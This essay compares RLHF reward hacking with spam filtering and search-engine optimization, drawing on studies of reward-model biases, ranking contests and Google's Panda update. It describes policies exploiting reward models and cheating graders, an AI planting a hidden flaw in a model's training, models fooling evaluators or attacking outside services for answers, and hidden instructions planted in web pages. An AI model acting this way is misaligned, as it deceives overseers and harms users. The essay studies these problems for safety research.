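Recipients recognize spam very easily. Graham remarked that a person hired to read someone's mail and throw out the spam would have little trouble. Retraining works in email largely because recipients soon label examples of every new trick, with little effort and mostly correctly. In RLHF, the reward model learns its raters' mistakes, so retraining can keep up only if raters can tell good answers from bad ones when the questions are hard.

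Leike argued in 2022 that human judges can often keep up with AI systems, because evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. A football fan can see which team is winning without being able to play, and a shopper can compare phones without knowing how to build one. If the same is true of alignment research, people can supervise AI systems that do this research faster than they could, with help from other AI systems that point out flaws. Leike cites an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws with such help than without it.

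Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% is less impressive than it looks. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, because surface features can mislead both in the same way. Two committees that both favor polished writing will agree about a polished paper with nothing in it.

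Leike acknowledges exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Code is harder to check when the reviewer can't safely run it, and harder still if its author is trying to hide something. In one of Leike's examples, a malicious AI system plants a flaw in a new model by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know the technique misses it. Leike expected models to learn to fool human evaluators "at some point", but thought imperfect measures could remain useful for a while.

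By 2026, Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic than ever. Anthropic tests its models with an automated auditor, an AI system that tries to provoke the model into misbehaving while another system scores the result. On this measure, which Leike calls "very imperfect", Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. But researchers could still read and understand what those models produced, which Leike describes as doing alignment "on easy mode". The team had also spent a good part of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, such as research judgment that nobody knows how to evaluate reliably, and made little progress.

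Leike's plan is to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, which would then take on the harder problem of superintelligence. People would not have to check a superintelligence, only research that the alignment team could follow because it is in their own field. But Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that most alignment research "requires research taste when evaluating". Evaluating such work is slower and less dependable than recognizing spam, which a recipient can do at a glance.

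## The view that training a model is too unlike spam for the comparison to hold

Some researchers reject the comparison with spam because spammers want to get past a filter and keep trying until they do, while a training algorithm doesn't want anything. But some of the other differences between spamming and RLHF leave a developer worse off than a mail operator.

### Nobody is looking for the flaw

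Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, makes this argument about computer security in general. Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI is nearly certain to end humanity, recommends that alignment researchers adopt a "security mindset". Pope replies that a defense that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt to it. He argues that a training method that gives models good values 99% of the time will, by contrast, keep doing so, because gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, won't adapt to defeat the method. Users who try to trick a finished chatbot are real adversaries, but that pressure comes from the users, not the model.

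Pope's point holds for a method that developers reuse from one training run to the next. Within a single run, though, the policy changes at every step, moving toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. Throughout the run, the policy is something like a spammer adapting to a filter. Pope advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions but admits that this is hard when developers don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards.

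*Optimization Amplifies* (Scott Garrabrant, 2018) explains why exploiting a judge's errors doesn't require intent. A number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 only about three times in 100,000, but the largest of a million such draws almost certainly exceeds 4. Similarly, picking the output with the highest score from many makes a judge's rare errors much more likely to affect the result.

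Suppose that an answer's quality and the judge's ordinary error both vary like Garrabrant's numbers, and that the score is their sum. Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that adds 10 points to the score and nothing to the quality. Someone generates a batch of answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers generated | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
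|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

Quality improves at first because the score partly reflects it. The phrase appears in about 63% of batches of 1,000, and an answer that contains it nearly always wins those batches. The winner is still better than a typical answer, whose quality is zero, but worse than the winner from a batch of 100.

Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a similar effect during training. The algorithm compares each answer's score with a baseline, making answers above it more likely and answers below it less likely. A small error in the reward model can lift a bad answer from just below the baseline to just above, and training then makes it more common. Ono and colleagues assume that such flips often cause reward hacking. Their method gives less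 weight to answers that a slight change in the reward model would move across the baseline. It reduced reward hacking and beat the alternatives in most of their tests, which fits the assumption but doesn't prove it.

Researchers describe this process in very different terms. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, write that the policy "actively tries" to exploit the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the same training as a statistical problem with no opponent, in which the KL penalty limits the damage from a poorly estimated reward. Both descriptions fit the same algorithm, but the adversarial one has been useful in practice. Tamber and colleagues treat search rankers and reward models as the same kind of model, one that scores text, and attack both in similar ways, such as swapping words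 or inserting an unrelated sentence. Training against a single attack often gave little protection from the others. Training against several together worked better, and policies trained with the resulting reward models did less reward hacking.

Intent would still make a difference, because a spammer can work out a filter's weakness before sending anything, whereas training can only reinforce answers that the policy actually gives. In the forum debate *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, the person asking calls it a "wrong framing" to imagine a system trying to break its own safety properties, since a system that tries is already unsafe. One reply describes an agent that values diamonds but has a slightly faulty idea of what a diamond is. When it searches for the plan that ranks highest by its values, it will find a way to make convincing fakes.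 Another participant objects that the agent's training rewarded it for making diamonds, so it has no reason to look for fakes.

RLHF can exploit a reward model whichever of them is right, because the training algorithm searches for the reward model's weaknesses even if the policy doesn't. An agent that also searched for weaknesses would add a further problem, and Pope agrees that a badly misaligned AI would be a real adversary. The OpenAI models that attacked outside services to get answers were already doing some of that searching.

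*Where does adversarial pressure come from?*, a short forum post, goes further and argues that every safety measure rests on assumptions, and that a system good enough at learning what is true will expose any that are false, whether or not it is an agent. This argument leaves out how knowledge becomes behavior. A model can learn that raters like long answers without writing longer ones itself. In RLHF, the reward turns that knowledge into behavior.

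### Developers can slow the policy down

RLHF is easier than spam filtering because developers can pause training or go back to an earlier version of the model. They can also raise the KL penalty so that the policy changes less. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), early training typically brings gains that match human preferences, so a developer who stops in time can keep them. The paper also offers a diagnostic tool for spotting reward hacking during training.

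But slowing the policy down also reduces the improvement from training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested this on coding tasks graded by a program. Without any restraint, the model cheated the grader 49.8% of the time when the test prompt matched the training prompt. A stronger KL penalty reduced the cheating, but mainly by preventing useful change, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method reduced cheating and kept the accuracy gain, so developers may be able to avoid this trade-off. However, the grader was a program, and human raters may have different weaknesses.

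The formula for the ideal trained policy shows how the penalty can suppress wanted changes along with unwanted ones. In the earlier example, training with β at 0.2 raised the share of bulleted answers from 25% to 98% and the share of correct answers from 0.1% to 13%. With β at 1, the shares reach only 48% and 0.27%. The stronger penalty removes nearly all of the gain in accuracy, while the share of bulleted answers still almost doubles.

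### The policy has nothing to sell

A spammer starts with an advertisement or a fraud and looks for a way to deliver it, whereas a policy starts with passable answers and nothing to hide. Pope warns against assuming that a system pursues whatever its training optimized. He argues that a language model trained to predict text has no desire to predict it well, just as water settles at the lowest level it can reach but doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower. RLHF therefore starts out easier than spam filtering, since most of the policy's answers don't need a disguise.

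RLHF is also harder than spam filtering because a policy, unlike a spammer, has no sales pitch that its changes might spoil. If vague answers score better than specific ones, training can remove the specific claims entirely, even though the user needed them. The KL penalty limits this somewhat, but only by keeping the policy close to the starting model, which may also be wrong about the question.

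### Much of the reward is for real help

The best reason to expect a better outcome from RLHF than from spam filtering is that a highly rated answer is often a good one, while every spam message that gets through is a failure. When a model learns to answer the question instead of rambling, its ratings go up and its answers get better.

Real help and surface features are hard to separate because they usually appear in the same answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more cautious. A reward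 model can't learn from that comparison alone which of these properties to reward. It would need other pairs, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one, judged by a rater who knows which is correct.

In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" that measures what looks good to people, and wrote that developers can't run RLHF for long before the policy learns to exploit it. His claim allows for large early gains, but implies that they run out and that a developer who wants more has to improve the reward model first.

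### Training scores every sample

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows every weight in the filter, though they thought this unlikely in practice. RLHF gives a model better feedback than most spammers get, because every sampled answer receives a numerical score that reflects even a slight improvement. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes three kinds of attacker: one with only a general idea of how the judge works, one that can query it, and one that also has its weights and code. Spammers are often the first kind, while a policy in training is effectively the second, which makes RLHF harder to defend than a spam filter.

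Developers can respond by keeping another judge out of training. If they use it only to examine the finished model, the policy gets no reward for fooling it. But according to the same essay, some optimization pressure remains whenever the judge's results affect what developers do next. A developer who tries twenty training runs and releases the one the hidden judge rates highest has optimized against that judge, though much more weakly than if the judge had scored every answer during training. The essay compares this to researchers who overfit to a test set by checking their results against it too often.

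### Raters may not recognize a bad answer

Email recipients usually recognize spam once they open it, but a rater may not know that an answer is wrong. This difference probably matters more than whether the model has any intent, because it determines which errors retraining can fix.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes repeated RLHF as a game between two players. One trains a reward model on all the human labels so far. The other, which the paper calls the adversary, trains a policy to get the highest score from that reward model. People then label the policy's answers, and the cycle repeats. Ideally, the process would find answers where the reward model is furthest from the true reward. But nobody knows the true reward of a new answer, so the process uses human feedback as a proxy.

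More frequent labeling helps when a policy learns to earn reward with a meaningless phrase, because raters will reject the phrase. It doesn't help when raters approve a convincing but false explanation, and retraining may even strengthen the reward model's error. Developers can give raters more time, better tools or expert help, but all of these raise the cost of each label.

A reward model only has to give accurate scores to the answers the current policy is likely to produce, and developers can collect new labels as those answers change. This is a much smaller task than resisting every conceivable attack, provided that the labels are correct.

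### One policy, many users

Email operators face many senders at once, each with different tricks. A developer has one model to watch, and can record all of its training answers and test it on the same questions after every change, which makes a flaw easier to study. A correction also reaches everyone who uses the updated model.

A flaw in a language model can reach everyone who uses it, whereas the words that got Graham-Cumming's test messages past a filter were tuned to a single user. Suppose an error appears in one answer in 1,000. A reviewer who reads 3,000 answers has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model gives ten million answers a day, about 10,000 of them will contain the error. Having one policy therefore makes RLHF easier if the reviewer recognizes the error, but an error the reviewer fails to recognize can spread much further than a typical spammer's trick.

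### Where the three views part

How much these differences matter is mostly an empirical question. People who expect RLHF to repeat the history of spam, people who trust retraining, and people who reject the comparison disagree on four points:

1. **Does pressure from a judge lower quality?** The pessimists expect extra effort to go into surface features. Critics of the comparison expect real improvement, at least while the judge is roughly right. Both can be true of the same training run at different times, so it matters how early quality starts to fall.
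2. **Can raters tell a good answer from a convincing one?** Retraining depends on it. If they can't, a fresh set of labels repeats the old mistakes, and the policy doesn't need any intent to benefit from them.
3. **How fast does a judge lose accuracy, and how fast can its operators restore it?** The lack of a human adversary suggests slower decay than in email, while a score for every sample suggests faster decay.
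4. **What can't be faked cheaply?** If some evidence of quality takes as much effort to imitate as to earn, a judge can reward it safely even under heavy pressure. Otherwise, developers have to keep finding new things to measure.

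## Whether web pages got worse as they were optimized for search rankings

Web search offers evidence on the first of these points because a web page, unlike a spam message, can get better as its author tries to satisfy the system that judges it. Nobody has measured the quality of pages consistently over the whole history of web search, so the evidence comes from shorter studies, some of the live web and some of contests in which researchers ran the ranking system themselves.

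### Google's Panda update

In February 2011, Google introduced Panda, a ranking change meant to push down sites that copied their content or offered readers little. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that it noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States, where it began. Fortune's *Google cuts its content farm subsidy* (2011) said the change followed "an extraordinary amount of complaining" about content farms and other poor results. eWeek named Demand Media's eHow as the sort of site Google was targeting. eHow was a harder case than ordinary spam because it published solid articles alongside poor ones.

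Google reportedly built Panda much as developers build a reward model. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search efforts, and Matt Cutts, who led its work against web spam, described the method to Wired in March 2011. Outside testers answered questions about sample sites, such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card. Engineers then looked for signals that could distinguish the sites testers trusted from the others. In May, Google (2011) published 23 similar questions, including whether an expert had written the article and whether it would fit in a printed magazine.

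Unlike a reward model, Panda could lower the ranking of a whole site because some of its pages were poor. Google advised owners to improve, merge or remove those pages. Deleting a bad page takes almost no effort and makes a site better, so the easiest response was also an honest one for sites with something worth keeping, though not for content farms that had only thin articles.

Google could also check Panda against data it hadn't used to build it. A week before the launch, it had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results, and Panda dealt with 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. In April, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began using the data on blocked sites in its ranking when it had high confidence (Google, 2011). The new signals affected about 2% of U.S. searches. They may well have helped, but Google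 could no longer treat agreement with users' blocks as independent evidence that the ranking was right. Site owners also had a new reason to get their rivals blocked.

By August, Panda covered most other languages, typically changing the results of 6% to 9% of searches in each. Google said its evaluation data showed better results across the board (*High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011)), but it was evaluating its own change. Kim, the engineer in the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, said in 2025 that people still complained most about page quality, and that AI was making it worse.

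The published questions also gave publishers something to imitate. A reader who wonders whether an expert wrote a page will probably look at the byline and the author's biography, and a publisher can invent both. Futurism reported in November 2023 that Sports Illustrated had run product reviews under the names of people who didn't exist, with computer-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher blamed an outside contractor and took the reviews down. Google had kept its ranking signals secret to make gaming harder, but publishers could still guess that a friendly author photo and a list of credentials might help.

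### A year of searches for product reviews

The most detailed study of the live web, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), covers product reviews. Their publishers have an unusually direct reason to chase rankings, because many reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader clicks or buys. The researchers wrote 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They began in August 2022 and repeated this about every two weeks from late October until September 2023, collecting 6.6 million results in all.

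They measured features of each page such as its length, reading ease, number of headings and affiliate links, and how often it repeated words. They classified a page as a review if its headings contained phrases like "top picks" or "we've tested". This method was right 79% of the time on a sample they checked by hand.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries through ChatNoir, a research search engine that does little more than match the words of a query to the words of a page. ChatNoir searches ClueWeb22, a collection of 200 million popular web pages. Few site owners have tried to rank well on ChatNoir, so its results give some idea of what a search for reviews returns when pages aren't optimized for the engine.

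| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classified as reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |

Affiliate links were at least 12 times as common in the commercial engines' results as in the wider collection. Much of that gap comes from the queries, since a search for the best headphones will return more sales pages than a random sample would. ChatNoir's 18% is the fairer comparison. Google returned 1.6 times as many pages with affiliate links as ChatNoir did, but it also returned 1.4 times as many reviews, so most of its excess could come from being better at finding what the searcher asked for. This explains less of Bing's excess, since Bing returned 1.5 times as many reviews as ChatNoir but 2.3 times as many affiliate pages.

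Bevendorff and colleagues also classified the sites that appeared most often. Of 45 such sites in Google's results, they classed four as outright spam, seven as review farms and only one as an authentic review site. Most of the rest were magazines and shops. Spam made up 23% of the frequent sites on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo. The two researchers who did the sorting agreed on 76% of sites. They mostly disagreed about whether a site was a review farm or a magazine, or a review farm or spam, and they settled these cases in the site's favor. If two specialists looking for low-quality content can't always tell it from a magazine, an ordinary searcher probably can't either.

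Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive wording. Across the 20 ranking positions, the correlation between position and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, about as strong as a correlation can be. (It is negative because the best position has the lowest number.) Because it is based on averages, it doesn't measure how closely rank and affiliate links are related for individual pages.

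Suppose the average number of affiliate links falls steadily from six at the top position to three at the twentieth, while individual pages vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 10. With hundreds of thousands of pages at each position, the averages form an almost perfect line. Across individual pages, though, the correlation between position and number of links is only about −0.09, and position explains less than 1% of the variation. Bevendorff and colleagues likewise report that they can detect a trend across millions of pages but can't predict where any one page will rank.

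The evidence on repetition is weaker still. One measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The average ratio was somewhat lower near the top of the rankings, with a correlation of 0.59, though the pattern did not hold among the first five results. But the ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because longer texts reuse more words. Since the higher-ranked pages were longer, their length may explain some of the apparent repetitiveness. The other measure, the share of small grammatical words, had a much stronger correlation with position.

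These statistics measure surface features too. Bevendorff and colleagues didn't check whether the recommended headphones were any good. Simple wording might mean an article is lazy or that it is clear, and affiliate links don't prove that a review is bad. The New York Times' Wirecutter earns affiliate commissions, and they use it as an example of an authentic review site.

Schultheiß and colleagues found that users saw less expertise in medical websites that were more heavily optimized. This is some evidence about quality, though users could misjudge medical expertise. It is also hard to find unoptimized pages for comparison. Lewandowski and colleagues estimated that at least 80% of web pages use some search engine optimization.

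### Gains that faded between updates

Google substantially changed its ranking eleven times while Bevendorff and colleagues were collecting results. Spam sites often dropped out of the results within two weeks of an update. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell sharply after September 2022 and again after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly made a partial recovery. Bevendorff and colleagues describe this as a constant struggle in which neither side wins for long.

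People who cite the study as proof of decline tend to leave out that Google still ended the year with less affiliate spam than it started with. Until August 2023, the average number of affiliate links fell by about 0.2 with each step down Google's results. In the last two collections it fell by only 0.07, so affiliate pages had less of an advantage. The study ended too soon to show whether this lasted. On Bing, the most link-heavy pages started with a very high number of links, which fell by almost 70% between February and August. Vocabulary became more repetitive on all the engines over the same year, so the remaining pages may have been getting worse in other ways.

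The spammers' methods help explain why the gains faded. Some sites began as apparently legitimate review pages and later switched to publishing lists scraped from Amazon. Others were established sites that a spammer had probably bought or hijacked. Among the sites that appeared frequently, magazines were the most common newcomers, and Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that adding a cheap review section to a respected title had become a profitable business. All of these methods use a reputation somebody else earned, which takes much less effort than building one, and a ranker that evaluates only the new text will miss this.

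In March 2024, Google banned each of these methods in its spam policies. The rules prohibit buying expired domains to rank poor content higher, hosting outside material mainly to exploit a site's reputation, and "scaled content abuse", which means producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Under the last rule, Google doesn't have to decide whether AI wrote a page, but it does have to judge the publisher's purpose, which is harder to observe than anything in the text. That April, Google said its changes had removed 45% of low-quality, unoriginal content from its results, but it didn't explain how it had measured this. In 2025, it told its quality raters to give the lowest score to pages that consist almost entirely of AI-generated or copied text with little effort or originality.

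### Contests in which authors edit pages to win

On the live web, search engines, publishers and searches all change at once. To avoid this, a group at the Technion in Israel ran ranking contests. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017), 52 students competed over 31 queries, such as "used car parts", for eight rounds, usually with five students per query. The students competing for a query all started with the same example of a relevant page. They submitted texts of up to 150 words, saw how the texts ranked, and revised them for the next round. High rankings earned extra credit toward the exam. The students didn't know how the ranker worked, except that it would penalize poor writing.

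The writers mainly copied previous winners. Texts that had lost several rounds before winning became steadily more like the previous winners, in features such as the share of query words they contained. A program with no information about the ranker could use this pattern to predict winners. When a new writer took first place, the program correctly classified 87.8% of the texts as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for assuming that every text would lose.

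Raifer and colleagues prove that copying the winner is a sensible strategy for an author who thinks that each feature has a single best level. Suppose query words make up 2%, 5% and 9% of three authors' texts, and the text at 5% wins. If scores rise to a peak and then fall, the peak must be somewhere between 2% and 9%. The author at 2% would gain nothing by using fewer query words, and a step toward 5% is the smallest change that might win. The author can follow this strategy without knowing why 5% worked or whether readers like it.

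The pages got worse as the rounds went on. Raters judged fewer of them relevant, and the ranker's results became less useful. Keyword stuffing (repeating query words unnaturally) mostly declined over the first few rounds, then rose from the fifth, after Raifer and colleagues had increased the reward for ranking well. They think the higher stakes led students to manipulate their texts more. The penalty for stuffing was fairly mild. If at least four of five annotators spotted it, the page had a 50% chance of dropping one place.

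But the contest's rules caused some of the decline in relevance. From the second round, the ranker gave half its weight to a page's distance from the original relevant example. The organizers advised students to make their pages different from that example, and had also told them that their pages needn't be relevant. Raifer and colleagues report that students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material.

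Copying winners seems to happen outside the classroom too. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) examined old versions of real web pages and found that pages that ranked poorly for a query later became more like the one that had ranked first. But the researchers had no direct evidence that the pages' authors were competing for those queries, and they ranked the pages themselves with a standard method, not with the search engine those authors would have been optimizing for.

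### Edits that kept or raised quality

Copying the winner can also improve a page. Goren and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, built a program that replaces one sentence of a page with one from a higher-ranked page. They trained it to choose swaps that would raise the page's rank and be hard for human readers to spot. They gave it 113 pages from the later rounds of Raifer and colleagues' contest and compared its edits with the students' edits.

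| Version of the page | Average rank (1 is best) | Relevant | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.25 | 82.3% | 100% |
| Edited by students | 3.33 | 79.6% | 99.1% |
| Edited by the program, for rank and coherence | 2.67 | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Edited by the program, for rank alone | 2.58 | 98.2% | 97.3% |

The last row counts against the idea that optimizing for rank makes pages worse. The program optimized only for rank, and the share of relevant pages rose from 82% to 98%. Quality fell slightly, but it didn't differ significantly from the quality of the students' pages. The program borrowed sentences from higher-ranked pages, which were probably more relevant to begin with. Copying therefore helps when those pages rank higher for a good reason, but otherwise it spreads their faults.

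The program made one edit to each of these pages. In a separate live contest over 15 queries, Goren and Tennenholtz let it keep editing the same pages for three rounds. Quality fell with each round, partly because the program sometimes inserted a sentence that the page already contained, though the share of relevant pages didn't fall. Its early edits had improved its ranking with little loss of quality, as critics of the spam comparison would expect, but repeated editing made the pages worse.

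In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) replaced the students with language models and trained one of them on a ranker's preferences. This is the closest search research comes to RLHF. For each of 450 queries, several copies of a model competed to rank first, and the researchers kept the highest- and lowest-ranked pages as a pair. They then trained the model to make pages like the highest-ranked one more likely and pages like the lowest-ranked one less likely. Their method, direct preference optimization, learns from such pairs without a separate reward model but keeps a form of the KL penalty.

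The model chosen for training had previously done worst of four. After training, it ranked first 60% of the time in contests of five models over 50 new queries, compared with 11% for its best rival. A model trained only on rewrites without competitors ranked first 29% of the time. Reaching 60% therefore depended on learning how rivals respond as well as what the ranker scores highly.

The winning pages weren't worse by Mordo and colleagues' measures. In most rounds, the trained model's pages stayed closer to the original text than its rivals' did, according to an automatic check of whether the original supported each sentence. In the first round, its pages were also significantly more relevant. That lead had shrunk by the thirtieth round because all the models had moved toward similar, highly relevant pages. These rankers scored a page by how well it matched the query, with no reward for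 drifting from the original, so the models had less to gain from adding noise than the students did in their contest.

Some of the model's skill carried over to rankers it hadn't trained on. After training on a ranker called Contriever, it won 58% of rounds under an older ranker that mostly matches words. After training on a different ranker, it won only 28% under Contriever, not significantly more than its best rival. A model that had learned only one ranker's quirks shouldn't do well under another, so the first result suggests it had learned something more general about relevance, though it could also have learned a weakness the two rankers share.

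The original pages in these contests were short and already highly relevant, and nobody tested whether the final pages were accurate. A page can address exactly the question a searcher asked and still give the wrong answer. This matters more for RLHF than for the contests, because users of a language model often rely on it for the answer itself.

How hard it is to raise a page's ranking may depend on how many queries the page has to serve. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) reports another set of contests, in which students tried to raise the same page's ranking for several queries at once. The students found this harder when the ranker was a neural network than when it combined hand-designed features. This result fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition for honest effort, since tricks for separate queries have to share one page, but the contests don't establish that the students turned to better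 writing instead of tricks.

### Writing pages for AI answer engines

Many people now read an AI-written answer with a few citations instead of a list of links, and publishers want to be cited. An ordinary search engine first retrieves a set of pages, and a language model then uses them to write the answer. A publisher can therefore optimize its pages for the search engine or for the language model.

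*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a page makes a language model cite it earlier, using more than 1,900 queries in six areas, including shopping, news and debates. Some rewrites made the text sound more authoritative, some added statistics, quotations or references, and others simplified the language. Most of these changes target the surface features that people worry about in RLHF.

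The methods that Puerto and colleagues tested rarely improved a page's ranking. Of the 54 combinations of method and subject area, only three brought a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. An authoritative tone moved shopping pages up by an average of 0.11 places with GPT-4o-mini and down by 0.53 with Claude. Adding statistics to pages about debates moved them down by at least 0.8 places with both models. The most successful method, putting a short summary at the top of the page, moved shopping pages up by 0.36 places. Such a summary may also be useful to human readers.

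The order in which the model received the pages mattered much more. Moving a shopping page to the best position in that list raised it by 2.77 places in the answer, nearly eight times the gain from adding a summary. The search engine normally decides the order, so publishers still have to rank well in search before the model processes their page. The model's bias toward the pages it receives first is also a weakness, because it doesn't depend on what they contain.

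Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that rewriting of this kind worked. Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the two studies measured success. The earlier study mostly counted how many words of the answer were about a page, but a model can discuss a page at length without recommending it first.

Puerto and colleagues tested only edits that an honest publisher might make, and they used two small models from 2024. Current models may respond differently. Other researchers have hidden instructions in pages that tell the model to recommend a product or ignore a competitor, and some of these attacks worked in small tests with invented products. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites evidence that language models used as rankers favor text written by language models. If so, an author could raise a page's ranking by having a model rewrite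 it without adding anything to it.

*CHASE* (2026) describes an explicit procedure for copying the winner in this setting. A language model ranks a set of documents five times, in shuffled order to reduce the effect of position, and the researchers average the results. They label the top 10% as winners and use the winners' average features as a target for the next stage. A program extracts these features from the text alone, so the target can include a winner's style but not whether its claims are true.

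A trick that raises a web page's ranking may not work for long. In Puerto and colleagues' tests, the average gain shrank as more publishers adopted the same method, and approached zero when all of them used it. This was unavoidable, because one page can move up only if another moves down. Readers could still benefit if every page added a good summary, or be worse off if every page added padding, but the rankings would be the same in both cases. A policy in RLHF has no rival publishers to cancel its gains. If a confident tone raises its score, the policy can use that tone in every answer and keep getting the higher reward until somebody changes the reward model.

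## Whether human preference data rewards length, formatting and agreement

A confident tone or a tidy layout can raise a policy's reward only if raters favor it and the reward model learns that preference. Researchers have measured both raters' preferences and what reward models learn from them, and have traced some of these preferences to the trained policy's behavior. The evidence is most detailed for length, which is easy to measure.

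### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF on three sets of preferences: people's comparisons of long answers to general questions, upvotes on technical question sites, and replies that a language model had written to be better or worse. Training lengthened the answers in all three cases. On general questions, the average grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

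To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and compared the trained and untrained models within each group.

| Source of preferences | Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | Accuracy of the reward model | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 2% |
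| Technical questions, upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 53% |
| Conversations, written by a model | 63.1% | 80% | 27% |

A rule that looks only at length beats chance at predicting which answer raters prefer, by roughly half as much as the full reward model does. Longer answers are often more complete, so this doesn't mean that half of what the reward model learned is superficial. But the human raters had only a mild preference for length, and training on it made answers more than twice as long.

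In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A panel of language models, standing in for human raters, preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time on general questions, close to the 58% for ordinary RLHF. Picking the longest of eight untrained answers won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained model's, so training toward a target length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to write more descriptively.

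They also balanced the data, removing comparisons until the longer answer won about as often as the shorter one. On general questions, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On technical questions, its accuracy was still 61.9%, and its scores barely correlated with length. The policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than the untrained model did, and the panel preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. So the upvotes contained useful information about quality that the preference for length had partly hidden.

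### Bold text, lists and emoji

In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the rejected ones. Lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *From Lists to Emojis*. Since stronger models might use more bold text and win for other reasons, they also ran a better-controlled test. They removed one kind of formatting from answers that had it, left everything else the same, and had several automatic judges choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each kind of formatting.

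| Judge | Chose bold text | Chose list | Chose emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |

The last three are open-source reward models. They differ in whether they favor emoji, so this bias seems to depend on the training data. OffsetBias is FsfairX retrained by other researchers to remove several known biases, but its preference for lists got stronger. People didn't judge these matched pairs, so the evidence that human raters favor formatting is weaker than the evidence that automatic judges do.

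Very little data can bias a reward model toward formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a set of about 72,000 comparisons, then added some in which the formatted version always won. Adding about 500 comparisons with bold text, or 0.7%, raised the reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Policies trained with biased reward models used more bold text and lists. The effect was strongest when the reward model kept scoring the policy's newest answers during training, as it does in standard RLHF.

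The bias was also fairly easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to score formatting separately from everything else, then ignored the formatting score. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%. On a standard test of reward models, accuracy stayed about the same for chat and safety questions and rose from 85% to 90% for reasoning. Deleting every comparison that contained formatting worked less well because it discarded 57% of the data. The test left out pairs in which only one answer had the formatting, so it can't show whether formatting is ever a useful clue to quality.

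The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) calls traits like length, formatting and agreement "survivor features". They are easy to measure, so they survive when a reward model reduces everything a rater cares about to one score.

### An audit of what a reward model learned

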